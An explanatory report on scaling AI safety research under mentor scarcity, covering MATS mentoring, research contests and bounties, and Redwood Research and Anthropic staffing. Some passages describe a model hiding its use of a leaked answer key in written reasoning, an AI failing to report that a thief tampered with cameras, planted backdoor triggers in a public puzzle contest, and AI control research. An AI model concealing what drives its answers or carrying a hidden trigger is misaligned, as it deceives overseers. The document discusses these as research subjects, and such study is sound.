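One problem was to work out how a tiny model adds five-digit numbers. A beginner could attempt this because the model was small, the right answers were known and Nanda had written a free software library for such experiments. A reader, Jay Bailey, made a spreadsheet of all the problems so that people could find others working on the same one.

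A list like this saves a supervisor time, because Nanda wrote it once and any number of people could use it without meeting him. But it only helps them choose a problem. Nanda warned that good research is a difficult skill and especially hard to learn without a mentor.

### Choosing eight people from 32

Nanda has people do some research before he commits to supervising them. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* describes the process for one 2025 round. Applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, with a list of suggestions from Nanda, and up to two more hours on a summary. The best 32 or so then entered a paid five-week online programme. They spent three weeks studying part-time and trying projects that lasted a few days, then two weeks working full-time in pairs on a research sprint. About eight of them, chosen largely on their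 sprints, went on to 12 weeks of research with Nanda.

He has used some version of this for years. In winter 2023–24 his fellows did a month of remote training that ended in a sprint, according to MATS. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) advertised another five-week programme for about 32 people.

The process gives Nanda the kind of evidence that employers want, but applicants bear much of the burden. Every hundred of them spend a total of at least 1,200 hours or so, and about three-quarters of those who reach the online programme go no further with him. Nanda admits that some find the competition very stressful, but says the median participant rated the programme as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. In one round, five of the people he didn't take found other MATS mentors, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their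 sprints.

All of Nanda's recent fellows have published a paper at a leading machine learning conference. Some had done very little interpretability research before, including five of the eight in one cohort. But they had outperformed most of a strong shortlist, so their success doesn't show that an ordinary newcomer would manage with as little supervision.

### Ninety minutes a week for each pair

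During the 12 weeks, each pair works on one paper and meets Nanda for an hour and a half a week, or 18 hours in total, with some help by text message in between. Four pairs take six hours of his time a week, or 45 minutes per fellow. At the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that also takes MATS fellows, each fellow meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, and two to three hours is not uncommon.

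Pairing newcomers reduces both the scoping work and the number of meetings, since eight people need only four projects. Partners can also solve many small problems together.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he could supervise eight fellows in about one evening a week. At the time he had about 16, which he called "kind of an issue", because he was bad at getting people to move on. A simple formula explains how the number doubled:

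fellows at one time = fellows starting each year × years each one stays

If Nanda takes eight people every six months, 16 start each year. He would have four at a time on average if each stayed for three months, and 16 if each stayed for a year. Those 16 would need a total of 12 hours of his time a week. Many MATS fellows stay on, and *Applying to MATS* estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme. An extension may produce a better paper, but it uses hours that could go to new people.

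Nanda thinks a little of his time can help a project a lot because research requires two kinds of skill. Writing code and running experiments take up most of a project, and he can't do that for his fellows. Judging which problem to study, when to give up and whether an experiment would settle anything takes years to learn but only minutes to apply. Researchers call this judgement "research taste", and Nanda describes his main role as lending his own to the fellows until they develop theirs.

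Nanda said he often doesn't read his fellows' code and just hopes it isn't full of bugs. Each pair therefore has to find many of its own mistakes, including the kind that newcomers tend to miss.

### Advice for a first project

Nanda's 2025 guide *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* advises people without a mentor to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. After that, it recommends working in sprints of one or two weeks, reviewing each sprint at the end, and switching to something else unless the project is going very well.

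The order in which newcomers should learn research skills depends on how soon they find out whether they were right. They can discover a bug in minutes or hours, but it may take weeks to learn whether they ran the right experiments and months to learn whether the idea was any good. Nanda therefore tells beginners to "cheat" at choosing problems by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor.

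Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic who also mentors MATS fellows, gives similar advice for experiments on language models. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024), he tells people to try the easiest test first, which may mean sending 10 to 100 messages to a chatbot. If the results look promising, they can add examples to the prompt, then generate many answers and keep the best, and train a model only if that isn't enough. He wants experiments that people run often to take no more than about 16 hours, so that they can run one overnight, look at the results in the morning and prepare the next one during the day. To save time, they can test a model on 300 to 1,000 examples instead of a full dataset.

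Perez asks junior collaborators to post a note at the end of each workday on what they did, what they will do next and what is holding them up. He doesn't always answer, but skimming the notes helps him notice when someone is spending time on the wrong thing. They bring results and a ranked list of next steps to the weekly meeting, because it is easier for others to judge a list of proposals than to come up with one. A researcher who worked with Perez said that his fellows still book too few meetings with him.

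Between them, Nanda and Perez suggest six properties that a good first project should have:

| Property | Why a beginner needs it |
|---|---|
| A precise question | They can tell when they have answered it |
| An existing model and codebase | They can start experiments without building tools first |
| A first result within days | They find mistakes and dead ends early |
| A baseline | They can tell whether an effect is larger than chance, or a new method better than a simple one |
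| A stopping rule | They don't carry on just because they have already spent weeks on it |
| Value even if the answer is no | They learn something, and so do other researchers |

Beginners should agree on the stopping rule before they start, because Nanda finds that many of them get far too attached to flawed ideas. The last property is the hardest to arrange, because other researchers will learn little from a negative result that everyone expected, even if it meets Perez's standard that every experiment is a win if you learn from it.

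### From a vague question to a six-week plan

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers want to read it for signs of dangerous intentions, so they need to know whether the reasoning reflects what drives the answer. A beginner can't start with that question, because it doesn't specify which model to study, what "drives" means, or what would count as evidence.

The supervisor first needs a cause of the model's answer that the researchers can control. A common method is to add a hint to the prompt. Suppose a model chooses B when it sees only the question, but D when the user adds that a professor thinks the answer is D. The hint probably changed the answer, and the researchers can check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

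The supervisor can now ask how often a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. They can also ask whether the reasoning acknowledges a leaked answer key, which the model shouldn't use, less often than it acknowledges a user's opinion.

Two fellows could study this with a model that anyone can download and 300 published multiple-choice questions. They would ask each question once without a hint, then pick a wrong option that the model didn't choose. They would then ask the question three more times: once without a hint, once with a user's opinion in favour of that option, and once with a leaked answer key that marks it as correct. The second run without a hint is the baseline, since a model may give different answers to the same question.

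| Week | What the pair does | What the supervisor asks at the weekly meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tries 50 questions and reads all the reasoning, with a first result by day three | Do the hints change any answers? |
| 2 | Runs all 300 questions, and each fellow separately labels whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint | Is the effect larger than chance, and do the labels agree? |
| 3 | Fixes the problems found so far and recommends whether to continue | Should the project continue? |
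| 4 | Repeats the experiment with 1,000 questions | Do the first results hold up? |
| 5 | Rewords the hints and tries a second model | What else could explain the results? |
| 6 | Writes up the results, with randomly chosen examples | Does the evidence support every claim? |

The project continues after week three only if each hint moves at least 10% more answers to the chosen option than the baseline, and the two fellows agree on at least nine labels in ten. Otherwise they switch to a reserve project that uses the same model and questions, such as testing whether deleting sentences from the reasoning changes the answer. Similar results from the two hints would also be informative, so they aren't a reason to stop.

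A made-up example shows why the baseline matters. Suppose the leaked key moves 72 of the 300 answers to the chosen option, and the reasoning acknowledges the key in 27 of those cases. The pair might report that the model failed to mention the key in 45 of 72 cases, or 63%. But if 12 answers also move to that option without any hint, about 12 of the 72 would probably have changed anyway, and in those cases the key had no influence for the model to acknowledge. If none of the 12 mentions the key, the corrected figure is 33 of 60, or 55%.

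The fellows need the larger experiment in week four to compare the two hints. With about 72 changed answers for each hint, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 16 percentage points in how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint. With 240 changed answers for each, that limit falls to about nine points.

Coding agents could now run much of this experiment in a day or two. The fellows would still have to read the reasoning, agree on what counts as acknowledging a hint, and decide whether to continue.

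### Why scoping takes scarce skill

The two fellows could probably carry out this plan, but they would have had trouble writing it. They might not have known that a model's answers vary between runs, or that people can disagree about whether a passing mention counts as an acknowledgement. The supervisor also has to know the literature, since researchers have already published several studies that use hints. Repeating one on a newer model is fine for practice, but a pair that wants to publish needs something new.

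Even an experienced researcher can't foresee every dead end. Perez says in *How I select alignment research projects* that he often spends about a day on quick experiments, shares the results with colleagues and uses their reactions to decide whether to continue. If a supervisor spends eight hours testing each idea and drops half of them, each surviving project takes 16 hours to find, compared with nine hours for the six weekly meetings in the plan.

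Fellows can do some of this testing themselves. In the group of mentors that includes Perez, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects at the start of the programme. Fellows then have about a week to try them before stating their preferences. But experienced people still have to think of projects worth pitching.

Project ideas also go out of date. In July 2024, about a year and a half after publishing his list of problems, Nanda added a note that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source. One reason was that it left out sparse autoencoders, a method for separating a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts. By August 2025 he was warning applicants that it was easy to waste effort on sparse autoencoders when a simpler method would do. He had also grown fairly pessimistic about completely reverse engineering a model, which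 he had defined as the field's aim in 2022. He wrote in the 2024 note that he hoped to have time for a new version one day. He now gives applicants his current suggestions instead, and updates them when he needs new fellows.

A project can also be easy because it has little to do with anything important. Nanda recommended arithmetic problems in 2022 because they were cleaner and easier to check, though he admitted they were less useful. He has since stopped recommending research on models trained on such problems because they are too artificial. *How to succeed as an early-stage researcher* suggests imagining that a project produces a strong, unexpected result and asking whether anyone would act on it.

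The six-week plan only partly passes this test. If the model often hid its use of a leaked answer key, developers would have a reason to trust written reasoning less. But they might reasonably doubt that a multiple-choice test is good evidence of whether a model would hide a plan during a long task. A more realistic experiment would be more useful, but it would take longer and be harder to interpret. The supervisor has to judge how much realism to give up so that two beginners can finish in six weeks.

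Published research agendas leave most of the scoping to the reader. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) is a review by about 30 researchers, including Nanda, from 18 organizations. Apollo Research combined their views for Schmidt Sciences, a research funder. The review covers large problems, such as how to divide a model's calculations into parts that people can understand. These may help an experienced researcher looking for a direction, but a newcomer would need someone to turn one into a project. Nanda has called the review a good way to see what is out there, but he warns beginners not to defer to it too much, because its contributors often hold strong and conflicting opinions.

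### Learning to choose questions

Fellows who always receive a ready-made project may learn to carry out research without learning to choose questions. A programme could then train hundreds of capable researchers and still produce few people able to direct them.

Perez puts execution first. In judging what makes a strong collaborator, he gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly and 20% to driving the project's direction. He gives execution even more weight for someone on a first project that Perez has scoped. He also thinks junior researchers will struggle if they just pursue whatever looks interesting, unless a mentor gives them a good direction.

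Nanda thinks people learn to choose research projects by doing them and seeing how they turn out. When a reader asked how a beginner could tell whether a question was worth studying, he recommended "just not caring" at first and learning how to do research. In *My Research Process* (2025), he argues that talent matters but that research taste is mostly learned. It develops slowly, because someone who finishes a project every three months sees how only four choices turn out each year.

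To speed this up, he suggests that fellows predict their mentor's answer before they ask a question, then discuss any difference. A fellow who did this five times at each of 12 weekly meetings would have 60 comparisons. In the six-week plan, the pair could write down its recommendation in week three before hearing the supervisor's. Nanda credits Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, with inspiring such exercises. Olah proposed some in *Research Taste Exercises* (colah, 2021) because he thought it was hard to practise choosing problems directly.

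The weakness of this method is that it teaches fellows to predict what their mentor thinks, and mentors can be wrong. A fellow who had learned to predict Nanda in 2022 would have shared his hopes for reverse engineering. To learn whether their judgement is good, fellows have to choose some questions themselves and see how they turn out. Nanda's selection process gives them a little practice at this, because they choose a problem for the application and several small projects during the online programme.

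Nanda partly accepts the objection. He told 80,000 Hours that the field still needs more people who can set new research agendas, and that a doctorate is often a better place to learn this than a company, because students have more freedom.

At least three of the about 50 people Nanda had mentored by 2025 have gone on to lead teams. Arthur Conmy leads an interpretability team under Nanda at Google DeepMind, and two others lead teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. Conmy also mentors at MATS, where he interviews people from Nanda's sprints whom Nanda has no room for. The share who become leaders may rise, because many of the 50 had finished only recently. But Nanda selects people who can already work fairly independently, so some of them might have become leaders without his help.

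## Prizes and bounties: research without a supervisor

In a prize contest, an organization publishes a problem, strangers work on it without a mentor, and judges award money to the best entries. Contests therefore offer newcomers money and someone to check their answers, which Nanda's list of 200 problems did not. A bounty is similar, but usually goes to whoever first solves one specific problem.

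The field has experimented with contests since at least 2017, when the AI Alignment Prize began. Its first two rounds drew 40 and 37 entries, but the next two drew only 12 and 10. The prize lacked prestige and took up a lot of the organizers' time.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a larger contest on a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Suppose an AI guarding a diamond knows that a thief has taken it and tampered with the cameras so that the diamond still seems to be there. The problem is to train the AI to report what it knows about the diamond rather than what a person watching the cameras would believe.

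The Alignment Research Center ran a contest in which entrants proposed a training method and the center's researchers looked for a situation in which it would fail. *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the kinds of failure the researchers already knew about, so entrants could find some of their own mistakes before anybody else read their work. A proposal that survived every kind of failure on the list would win at least $5,000, and a promising idea that was new to the center could win $50,000. One participant spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest and came to understand the problem well, but didn't find an idea he was excited about.

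The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Another 24 proposals received honourable mentions of $1,000 each, bringing the total to $274,000. No proposal won a $50,000 prize. Several proposals contained ideas or objections that were new to the center, but most explored approaches its researchers had already considered. The researchers had underestimated how similar the proposals would be.

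The center wanted to find new ideas and also to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. For the second aim it offered some supervision, promising to answer every question, however basic, and to comment on rough outlines if it had time.

Judging was also hard. The center admitted to making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and it had no time to correct its mistakes. In one long online exchange, an entrant argued that the judges had misunderstood his proposal. The researcher who replied eventually realized he had been looking at another of the entrant's submissions. He then agreed that the idea was more promising than similar ones, though he still suspected it would fail.

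The center didn't report how long the judging took. If its researchers averaged one hour per proposal, the total was 197 hours. Nanda could have supervised almost 11 pairs of fellows in that time, at 18 hours of meetings per pair.

The Alignment Research Center later ran a contest on two precise mathematical problems, for which a correct answer would have been much easier to recognize. *Matrix completion prize results* reports no complete solution and three partial prizes of $500. The center's researchers learned that they had probably not overlooked a simple answer, which may have saved them some time.

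### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Larger language models usually perform better than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger models perform worse. Ethan Perez was one of the organizers. Another, Kim (2022), told readers in *Inverse Scaling Prize ($100k grand prize) submissions are open!* that they didn't need extensive experience with machine learning.

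Entrants submitted at least 300 test questions with answers, an explanation of why the task mattered, and results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organizers then ran the questions on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind. This was a good safeguard, because entrants might have chosen questions that happened to produce poor results only on the models they could use.

One winning task asked models to end the sentence "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder" instead, presumably because they had memorized the saying more thoroughly.

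As McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report, the contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds, some of them improved versions of earlier ones:

| Tier | Prizes offered | Value of each | Prizes awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand prize | 1 | $100,000 | 0 |
| Second prize | 5 | $20,000 | 0 |
| Third prize | 10 | $5,000 | 11 |

The organizers therefore paid out at most $55,000, or 22% of the money on offer. They withheld the larger prizes mainly because no entry made a strong enough case that the failure would matter in the real world. People had to judge this, although a computer could measure whether larger models did worse. Nine organizers signed *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners*, which also thanks 17 volunteer reviewers.

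Even the measurable part needed some expert attention. In one winning task, which tested a simple rule of logic, the correct answer was always "yes", so a model that answered "yes" every time would have got a perfect score. A reader pointed this out when the organizers announced the winners, and their paper later listed it as a limitation.

The organizers published the winning datasets, and the winners became co-authors of the paper. Many of the failures went away in larger models. Google researchers found that performance on two of the four first-round winning tasks started to improve again in a large enough model, and GPT-4 answered the logic questions almost perfectly. The contest therefore found few lasting defects, but it gave good evidence that a trend in small models can reverse in larger ones. The entrants produced this useful result without supervision, although it took 26 organizers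 and reviewers to get 11 winning tasks.

### Contests with answers that a computer can check

Judging is much easier when a computer can score the entries. The ARC Prize, which has no connection to the Alignment Research Center, tests AI systems on puzzles that people can solve without training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report, states that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to the automatically scored competition between March and November 2025. A separate competition for papers, which people had to read, received 90 entries. The puzzles measure ability rather than safety, but the difference shows how many more entries organizers can accept when nobody has to read them.

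In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find hidden triggers in three language models. Each model behaved normally until it received a particular kind of input. AI developers want to be able to find such triggers because an attacker could plant one in a model.

According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by one of the entrants, about 15 people solved a smaller warm-up model, whose trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. Three people fully solved the first of the three main models, but nobody fully solved the others. An expert could check a proposed trigger by typing it in and seeing what the model did.

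The organizers had more work to do beforehand. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by another entrant, says they apparently used 20,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to prepare the models. The warm-up trigger was still broader than they intended, and often worked when somebody just mentioned pi. The main models were also too large for most people to run at home, so entrants without much computing power depended on access that Jane Street provided.

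An earlier contest on MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page also asked people to find behaviour that the organizers had planted in a model. Two of its five successful entries found all four hidden features. Contests like these are good for testing search methods because the organizers already know what there is to find, but in most safety research nobody knows the answer beforehand.

### A public board of bounties

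In late 2025 Boyd Kane, who was about to start a MATS fellowship, proposed a public website for research bounties. Researchers would post open questions, organizations would offer money for answers, and anyone could try. He worried that fellowships were turning away people who could do useful research, and doubted that hiring more mentors and research managers would be enough.

Kane compared training programmes by how many people they can take and how much they reveal about each person's ability. Fellowships produce strong evidence about few people, while online courses and bootcamps produce weak evidence about many. He thought bounties might be open to many people and still produce strong evidence, because anyone could attempt one but a winner would have answered a question that an expert cared about. Some software companies already use bounties in hiring, occasionally in place of an ordinary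 interview.

A bounty would also help people choose what to work on. Kane had avoided some questions because he feared they were dead ends for reasons he couldn't see. If Anthropic offered $10,000 for work on a question, he would have some reason to think it was worth his time. A mentor also helps researchers choose questions, but can then advise them when the first experiment fails, which a bounty can't do.

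Kane recognized that somebody would have to check the answers. The researcher who posed the question could do it, but might receive a lot of poor papers. Paying reviewers a share of the bounty could give them a reason to approve bad work. He therefore suggested using a prediction market, where people might bet on whether a paper answering the question will have a certain number of citations by a certain date.

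Suppose an organization bets $9,000 that no such paper will appear. Researchers who have written one bet $1,000 against it just before they publish. If other researchers cite the paper often enough, its authors collect the whole $10,000, a profit of $9,000. Otherwise the organization collects the money.

No one has to appoint a judge, because researchers judge the paper when they decide whether to cite it. But citations are a poor measure of whether a paper answers its question. One commenter objected that they favour people with academic connections, and that a year is a long time to wait for feedback. The authors also need money for the bet, and another trader who hears about the paper could bet first and take some of the reward. Kane said he wasn't fully convinced by the idea himself.

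### Nanda's objection and the cost of living

Nanda replied that checking answers takes so much time that bounties would do little to relieve the shortage of mentors. He also thought it was hard to find questions that are both important and precise enough for a bounty. He expected an hour he spent mentoring MATS fellows to produce more research than an hour he spent writing and judging bounties.

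Nanda is an unusually efficient mentor, so bounties might compare better with mentoring for someone who needs three hours a week to supervise one fellow. But he has also spent years writing problems for strangers and knows how much work it takes to make them clear.

Another commenter pointed out that researchers have to pay for food, rent and computing before they win anything. He said he could justify nine months of work if he had a grant of £40,000 a year and would probably earn a £20,000 bounty at the end. He couldn't justify working unpaid for a bounty of £60,000, even if he would probably win it, because he would be broke if he failed or somebody else solved the problem first. The grant and smaller bounty would probably pay him £50,000, so he would give up £10,000 for the security of a salary.

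An investor could pay him a salary in return for most of the bounty, but would have to judge whether he was likely to succeed. The commenter thought that anyone able to do this should be hired to make grants instead. Bounties for long projects would then depend on people with this judgement, whom Coefficient Giving has struggled to hire. Small bounties avoid much of this problem, since people can work on them in the evenings, but few important questions are small enough for that.

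Oscar Delaney adds in *AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026) that competitors have less reason to share early results, so several teams may waste time on the same failed approach. Smaller payments for partial results and informative failures would help if winners had to publish their findings, but judges would then have more entries to assess.

Kane still saw some promise in bounties, but he conceded that he wasn't sure how to run them without placing a significant burden on researchers. He thought bounties would reduce the work of operations staff, because entrants wouldn't need visas, housing or stipends. Language models could also reject careless papers by checking whether they cover earlier work and answer the question, although he doubted that the models could yet do a full review.

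### When judging takes less time than supervising

Nanda's objection compares how much expert time each approach needs for one useful result. For a contest, this is:

expert hours per useful result = hours to set up ÷ useful results + hours to judge an entry ÷ share of entries that are useful

One in nine entries to the Inverse Scaling Prize won, so for every hour judges spent on each entry, they spent nine hours per winner.

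The table below compares hypothetical contests and bounties with Nanda's 18 hours of meetings. It assumes that he also spends 16 hours finding a project for each pair, and that a contest takes 40 hours to set up because strangers need more precise instructions.

| Arrangement | Hours to set up | Hours supervising or judging | Useful results | Hours per useful result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising one pair | 16 | 18 | 1 | 34 |
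| Contest with 99 entries, five hours each | 40 | 495 | 11 | 49 |
| Contest with 99 entries, 15 minutes each | 40 | 25 | 11 | 6 |
| Bounty with 20 entries, five hours each | 40 | 100 | 1 | 140 |
| Bounty with 20 entries, 15 minutes each | 40 | 5 | 1 | 45 |

Contests use much less expert time than supervision when answers are quick to check and one problem can produce many useful results. Both conditions matter. In the last row, checking takes almost no time, but the expert still spends 40 hours preparing a problem that yields one result.

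In these figures, a prize-winning dataset counts as much as a published paper, which favors contests. A supervised pair also learns from the mentor, whereas most entrants get little feedback. The Alignment Research Center warned that failing to win wasn't a consistent sign that a proposal lacked value. A bounty board might therefore give employers good evidence about its winners but almost none about the other entrants.

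But judges don't have to be mentors. The Inverse Scaling Prize found 17 volunteers to review entries, most of whom probably couldn't have committed to supervising someone for three months. Organizers can also limit how much judges read. *Judging Criteria*, a guide for a contest on reasoning with AI tools, lets entrants submit as much code as they like but restricts what a judge reads with full attention to about ten pages.

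Delaney thinks prizes suit devices that verify what computer chips are used for, because organizers can specify in detail what such a device must do. He is less hopeful about prizes for alignment, and thinks policy research is probably a poor fit because proposing a policy can be easier than deciding whether it is good. He also suggests that funders could delay judging until AI systems can do more of it, but entrants who need the money for rent would have to wait even longer.

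A funder could reasonably offer a bounty for finding a hidden trigger in a model, since anyone can test the answer in a few minutes. If it offered one for the best study of whether a model's written reasoning is honest, an expert would have to read every entry, look for bugs and decide whether the experiment supported the conclusion. A supervisor does the same jobs, but the expert would do them after the work was finished, too late to suggest a better experiment.

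## Redwood Research, Anthropic and Google DeepMind: few research leads, many engineers

Most safety teams at AI companies and the larger technical nonprofits have a few research leads and a larger number of engineers. The engineers build and run experiments on AI models. The research leads choose the team's questions, judge its results, and can correct an experiment while it is running.

Building and running the experiments takes far longer than judging them, as in Nanda's projects, so one lead can in principle keep many engineers busy. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in 2024 that one of the team's main papers would have been impossible without research engineers who could solve hard engineering problems.

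One of the people behind MATS's 2024 interviews estimated that each manager lets an organization hire five to ten more iterators, who run experiments within an existing agenda, and credited the manager with about half of the team's output. That would make one manager worth 2.5 to 5 ordinary hires. The estimate holds only if the organization can find the iterators and could not have hired them without the manager. Somebody also has to know what research they should do, which proved to be the harder part at Redwood Research.

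### Redwood's growth and contraction

Redwood began its safety research in mid-2021 with six or seven staff. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, co-founder Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who joined at the end of 2021 and is now chief scientist, look back on what happened next.

Redwood's founders planned to double the technical staff every six months, which would have increased it from six people to 96 in two years. Funding was plentiful and many talented people wanted to work on AI safety. The founders also expected to quickly become better than others at managing large amounts of research. Shlegeris now calls the plan foolish.

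In October 2021 Redwood's leaders said they would collect some of their project ideas from researchers across the field, hire people to carry them out and provide the management. They already worried about keeping the organization coordinated as it grew.

| Date | People at Redwood |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Six or seven staff |
| October 2021 | Ten staff |
| Mid-2022 | About 20, including many interns |
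| March 2023 | Ten researchers, including people on work trials |
| Late 2023 | Four full-time staff |
| Some time later | Shlegeris and Greenblatt only |
| Around mid-2025 | 12 full-time staff, plus interns and MATS fellows |

Redwood also trained people it did not employ. In December 2021 it brought about 40 people to Berkeley for three intensive weeks at its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB). Shlegeris modelled it on a programming bootcamp he had attended, where learners could work for hours without a break because somebody nearby could help when they got stuck. A later bootcamp, REMIX, brought in 30 to 50 junior people in the winter of 2022–23 to do interpretability projects.

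The bootcamps seem to have helped the wider field. Shlegeris thinks perhaps a majority of MLAB's participants now work on AI safety, though many would have done so anyway. METR, then called ARC Evals, said in 2023 that Redwood's programmes were its largest source of recruits, supplying three employees and two people on trial. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a Coefficient Giving staff member, reports a 2023 survey in which seven of 329 respondents named MLAB or REMIX among the four main influences on their careers. That is a respectable number for two short programmes, although the funder found some respondents through organizations that run such programmes.

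A few instructors can teach the same material to 40 people, but research projects need more individual direction. REMIX also brought in dozens of beginners to do interpretability research when Redwood's own leads were losing confidence in it. Greenblatt recalls that they were already much more pessimistic about interpretability before REMIX began. During a week's break in the bootcamp, Shlegeris wondered whether it was worth so much of Redwood's effort.

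The staff then shrank for several reasons. Many posts had been temporary. Some people left to keep working on interpretability, and Shlegeris wanted some of the others to go. One project in 2023 was short of ideas rather than labour, so the people who joined it got less done than they or Redwood had hoped. Later that year the leaders considered closing Redwood and joining AI companies, and they told staff who asked that they had no job security. The staff therefore fell to a low of two people partly because Redwood's plans had changed.

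Shlegeris's main lesson is that an organization should work out what it wants to be good at before it hires many people. He regrets that he chose interpretability partly because it suited his talent for mathematics, and thinks Redwood should have started with a month-long project, since its first attempt was likely to go badly. Greenblatt thinks many of the mistakes came from the leaders' inexperience. They were not yet good at deciding which project to try first or when to give one up. Hiring more managers or giving the existing leads more time would not have corrected that.

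Redwood nearly hired two experienced researchers, Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah, but Perez went to Anthropic and Shah stayed at Google DeepMind. Shlegeris thinks a larger staff would have worked far better with either of them. Greenblatt is less sure, because Perez knew less then than he does now. The field was so young that even the supervisors Redwood might have hired were still learning to direct research.

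### The 2023 critique and Redwood's reply

In March 2023, a group of critics writing under a pseudonym argued that Redwood had produced too little for the roughly $14 million it had received for its own work. They said it had few senior machine learning researchers. The most experienced had spent four years at OpenAI, which the critics compared to having just finished a doctorate.

They blamed this lack of experience for two abrupt changes of research direction, each of which led to several people losing their jobs. They also said that many REMIX projects had failed predictably because the participants had too little mentoring. They estimated that 25 to 30% of Redwood's spending went to expanding projects before it had a research agenda it was confident in. Their complaints about management included work trials of up to four months and dismissals with little warning.

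For comparison, they cited Sergey Levine's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, which listed two postdoctoral researchers, 22 graduate students and 29 part-time undergraduates, so one experienced professor can evidently run a large group. They judged that five of the lab's 30 papers from 2022 were about as good as Redwood's, though the lab had a much smaller budget. But Levine's papers were less relevant to AI safety, and Redwood was less than two years old and trying to solve problems that few people had worked on.

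Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, agreed that its output was too low. He said its most important mistake was trying to grow too quickly, which strained inexperienced managers and contributed to the other mistakes. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had warned him about this several times. He had feared that if Redwood waited to grow until its plans were very clear, it would learn more slowly and give fewer people a chance to contribute. He now thought he had been wrong, and expected a smaller staff to get better management.

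Thomas rejected the charge that Redwood had not understood earlier research, but did not directly address the lack of senior researchers. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, defended its leaders on that point. He considered Shlegeris as good as a research scientist at a top university, though weaker at running machine learning experiments. He also said that after an ambitious project fails, it is easy to claim that the failure was obvious.

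Another commenter objected that advising Redwood to hire senior researchers was of little use, because they are among the scarcest people in the field. Their scarcity is a good reason not to blame Redwood for failing to find them, but it is also a reason to hire fewer juniors until somebody can direct them, which Redwood could have done even without senior hires.

### A smaller Redwood and the 2026 grant

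Redwood did some of its best-known work with very few people. An average of two or three people spent about four months on its first study of AI control, which concerns how to use an AI safely even if it is working against its developers. A follow-up took 16 or 17 months.

The follow-up was technically harder, but Shlegeris and Greenblatt also blame the way they organized it. People joined and left, many were inexperienced, and for part of the time only Aryan Bhatt worked on it full-time. Greenblatt thinks projects often go faster when a few people take responsibility for everything, because they spend less time waiting for one another. Shlegeris points out that the first study also benefited from dividing the work, since he built a second test while Greenblatt ran experiments on the first one.

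Although the project was slow, Shlegeris says many of the people who worked on it became much better researchers and went on to do productive work at Redwood. Bhatt, who led the study, is now a senior member of the technical staff. MATS's *Redwood Research* page lists him as a mentor, along with Julian Stastny, who leads one of Redwood's teams, and Adam Kaufman, who first came to Redwood as a MATS fellow. Redwood therefore has several people besides its two leads who can direct newcomers, which it lacked in 2021.

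In 2026 Coefficient Giving said it had recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research to expand. That compares with about $14 million for Redwood's own work in its first two years. Redwood advertises for technical, generalist and operations staff, and directs people who want fellowships to MATS and the Astra Fellowship. It does not appear to have announced how many people it wants to hire.

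As an invented example, if half the money went on computing and data and each employee cost $400,000 a year, Redwood could pay about 44 people. If six of them could lead research, each would direct six or seven others. That seems manageable if the six are good managers, but it would be a big change for an organization that had 12 full-time staff in 2025.

Redwood could also use the money to save staff time. In the podcast, Shlegeris was considering a dataset that might cost $1 million, and guessed that an employee could halve the price with two weeks' work. He thought the saving was probably worth the time, partly because he was unsure of future funding. Greenblatt was tempted to pay more and finish sooner. Saving $250,000 per week of work is hard to turn down, but with more money, Redwood could pay for speed when the saving is smaller.

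### Anthropic's managers and fellows

In 2024, Anthropic wanted managers who had experience in research or engineering, had managed people and projects, and were enthusiastic about their team's research. Such a manager can understand an engineer's problems without setting the research agenda. But few people have this combination, a difficulty Ryan Kidd of MATS described as having to hit two bullseyes.

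The Anthropic Fellows Program lets the company's researchers direct people who are not employees. It began as a pilot in which Anthropic planned to match 10 to 15 fellows with staff mentors for six months. It now lasts four months and runs several times a year. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and work out the details with their mentor.

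Fellows mostly use models and tools available outside the company, according to Anthropic's advertisement for the cohorts that began in May and July 2026. This makes supervision easier because mentors do not have to teach temporary researchers the company's internal systems. Fellows also gain skills they can use elsewhere, though some questions about Anthropic's own models may be impossible to study with outside tools and models.

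The same advertisement offered a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. At those rates, a four-month fellowship costs roughly $125,000, excluding the mentor's time. Anthropic can clearly afford this. Its announcements do not give the number of fellows per mentor, so they do not show whether the programme grew by adding mentors, as MATS did, or by giving each mentor more fellows.

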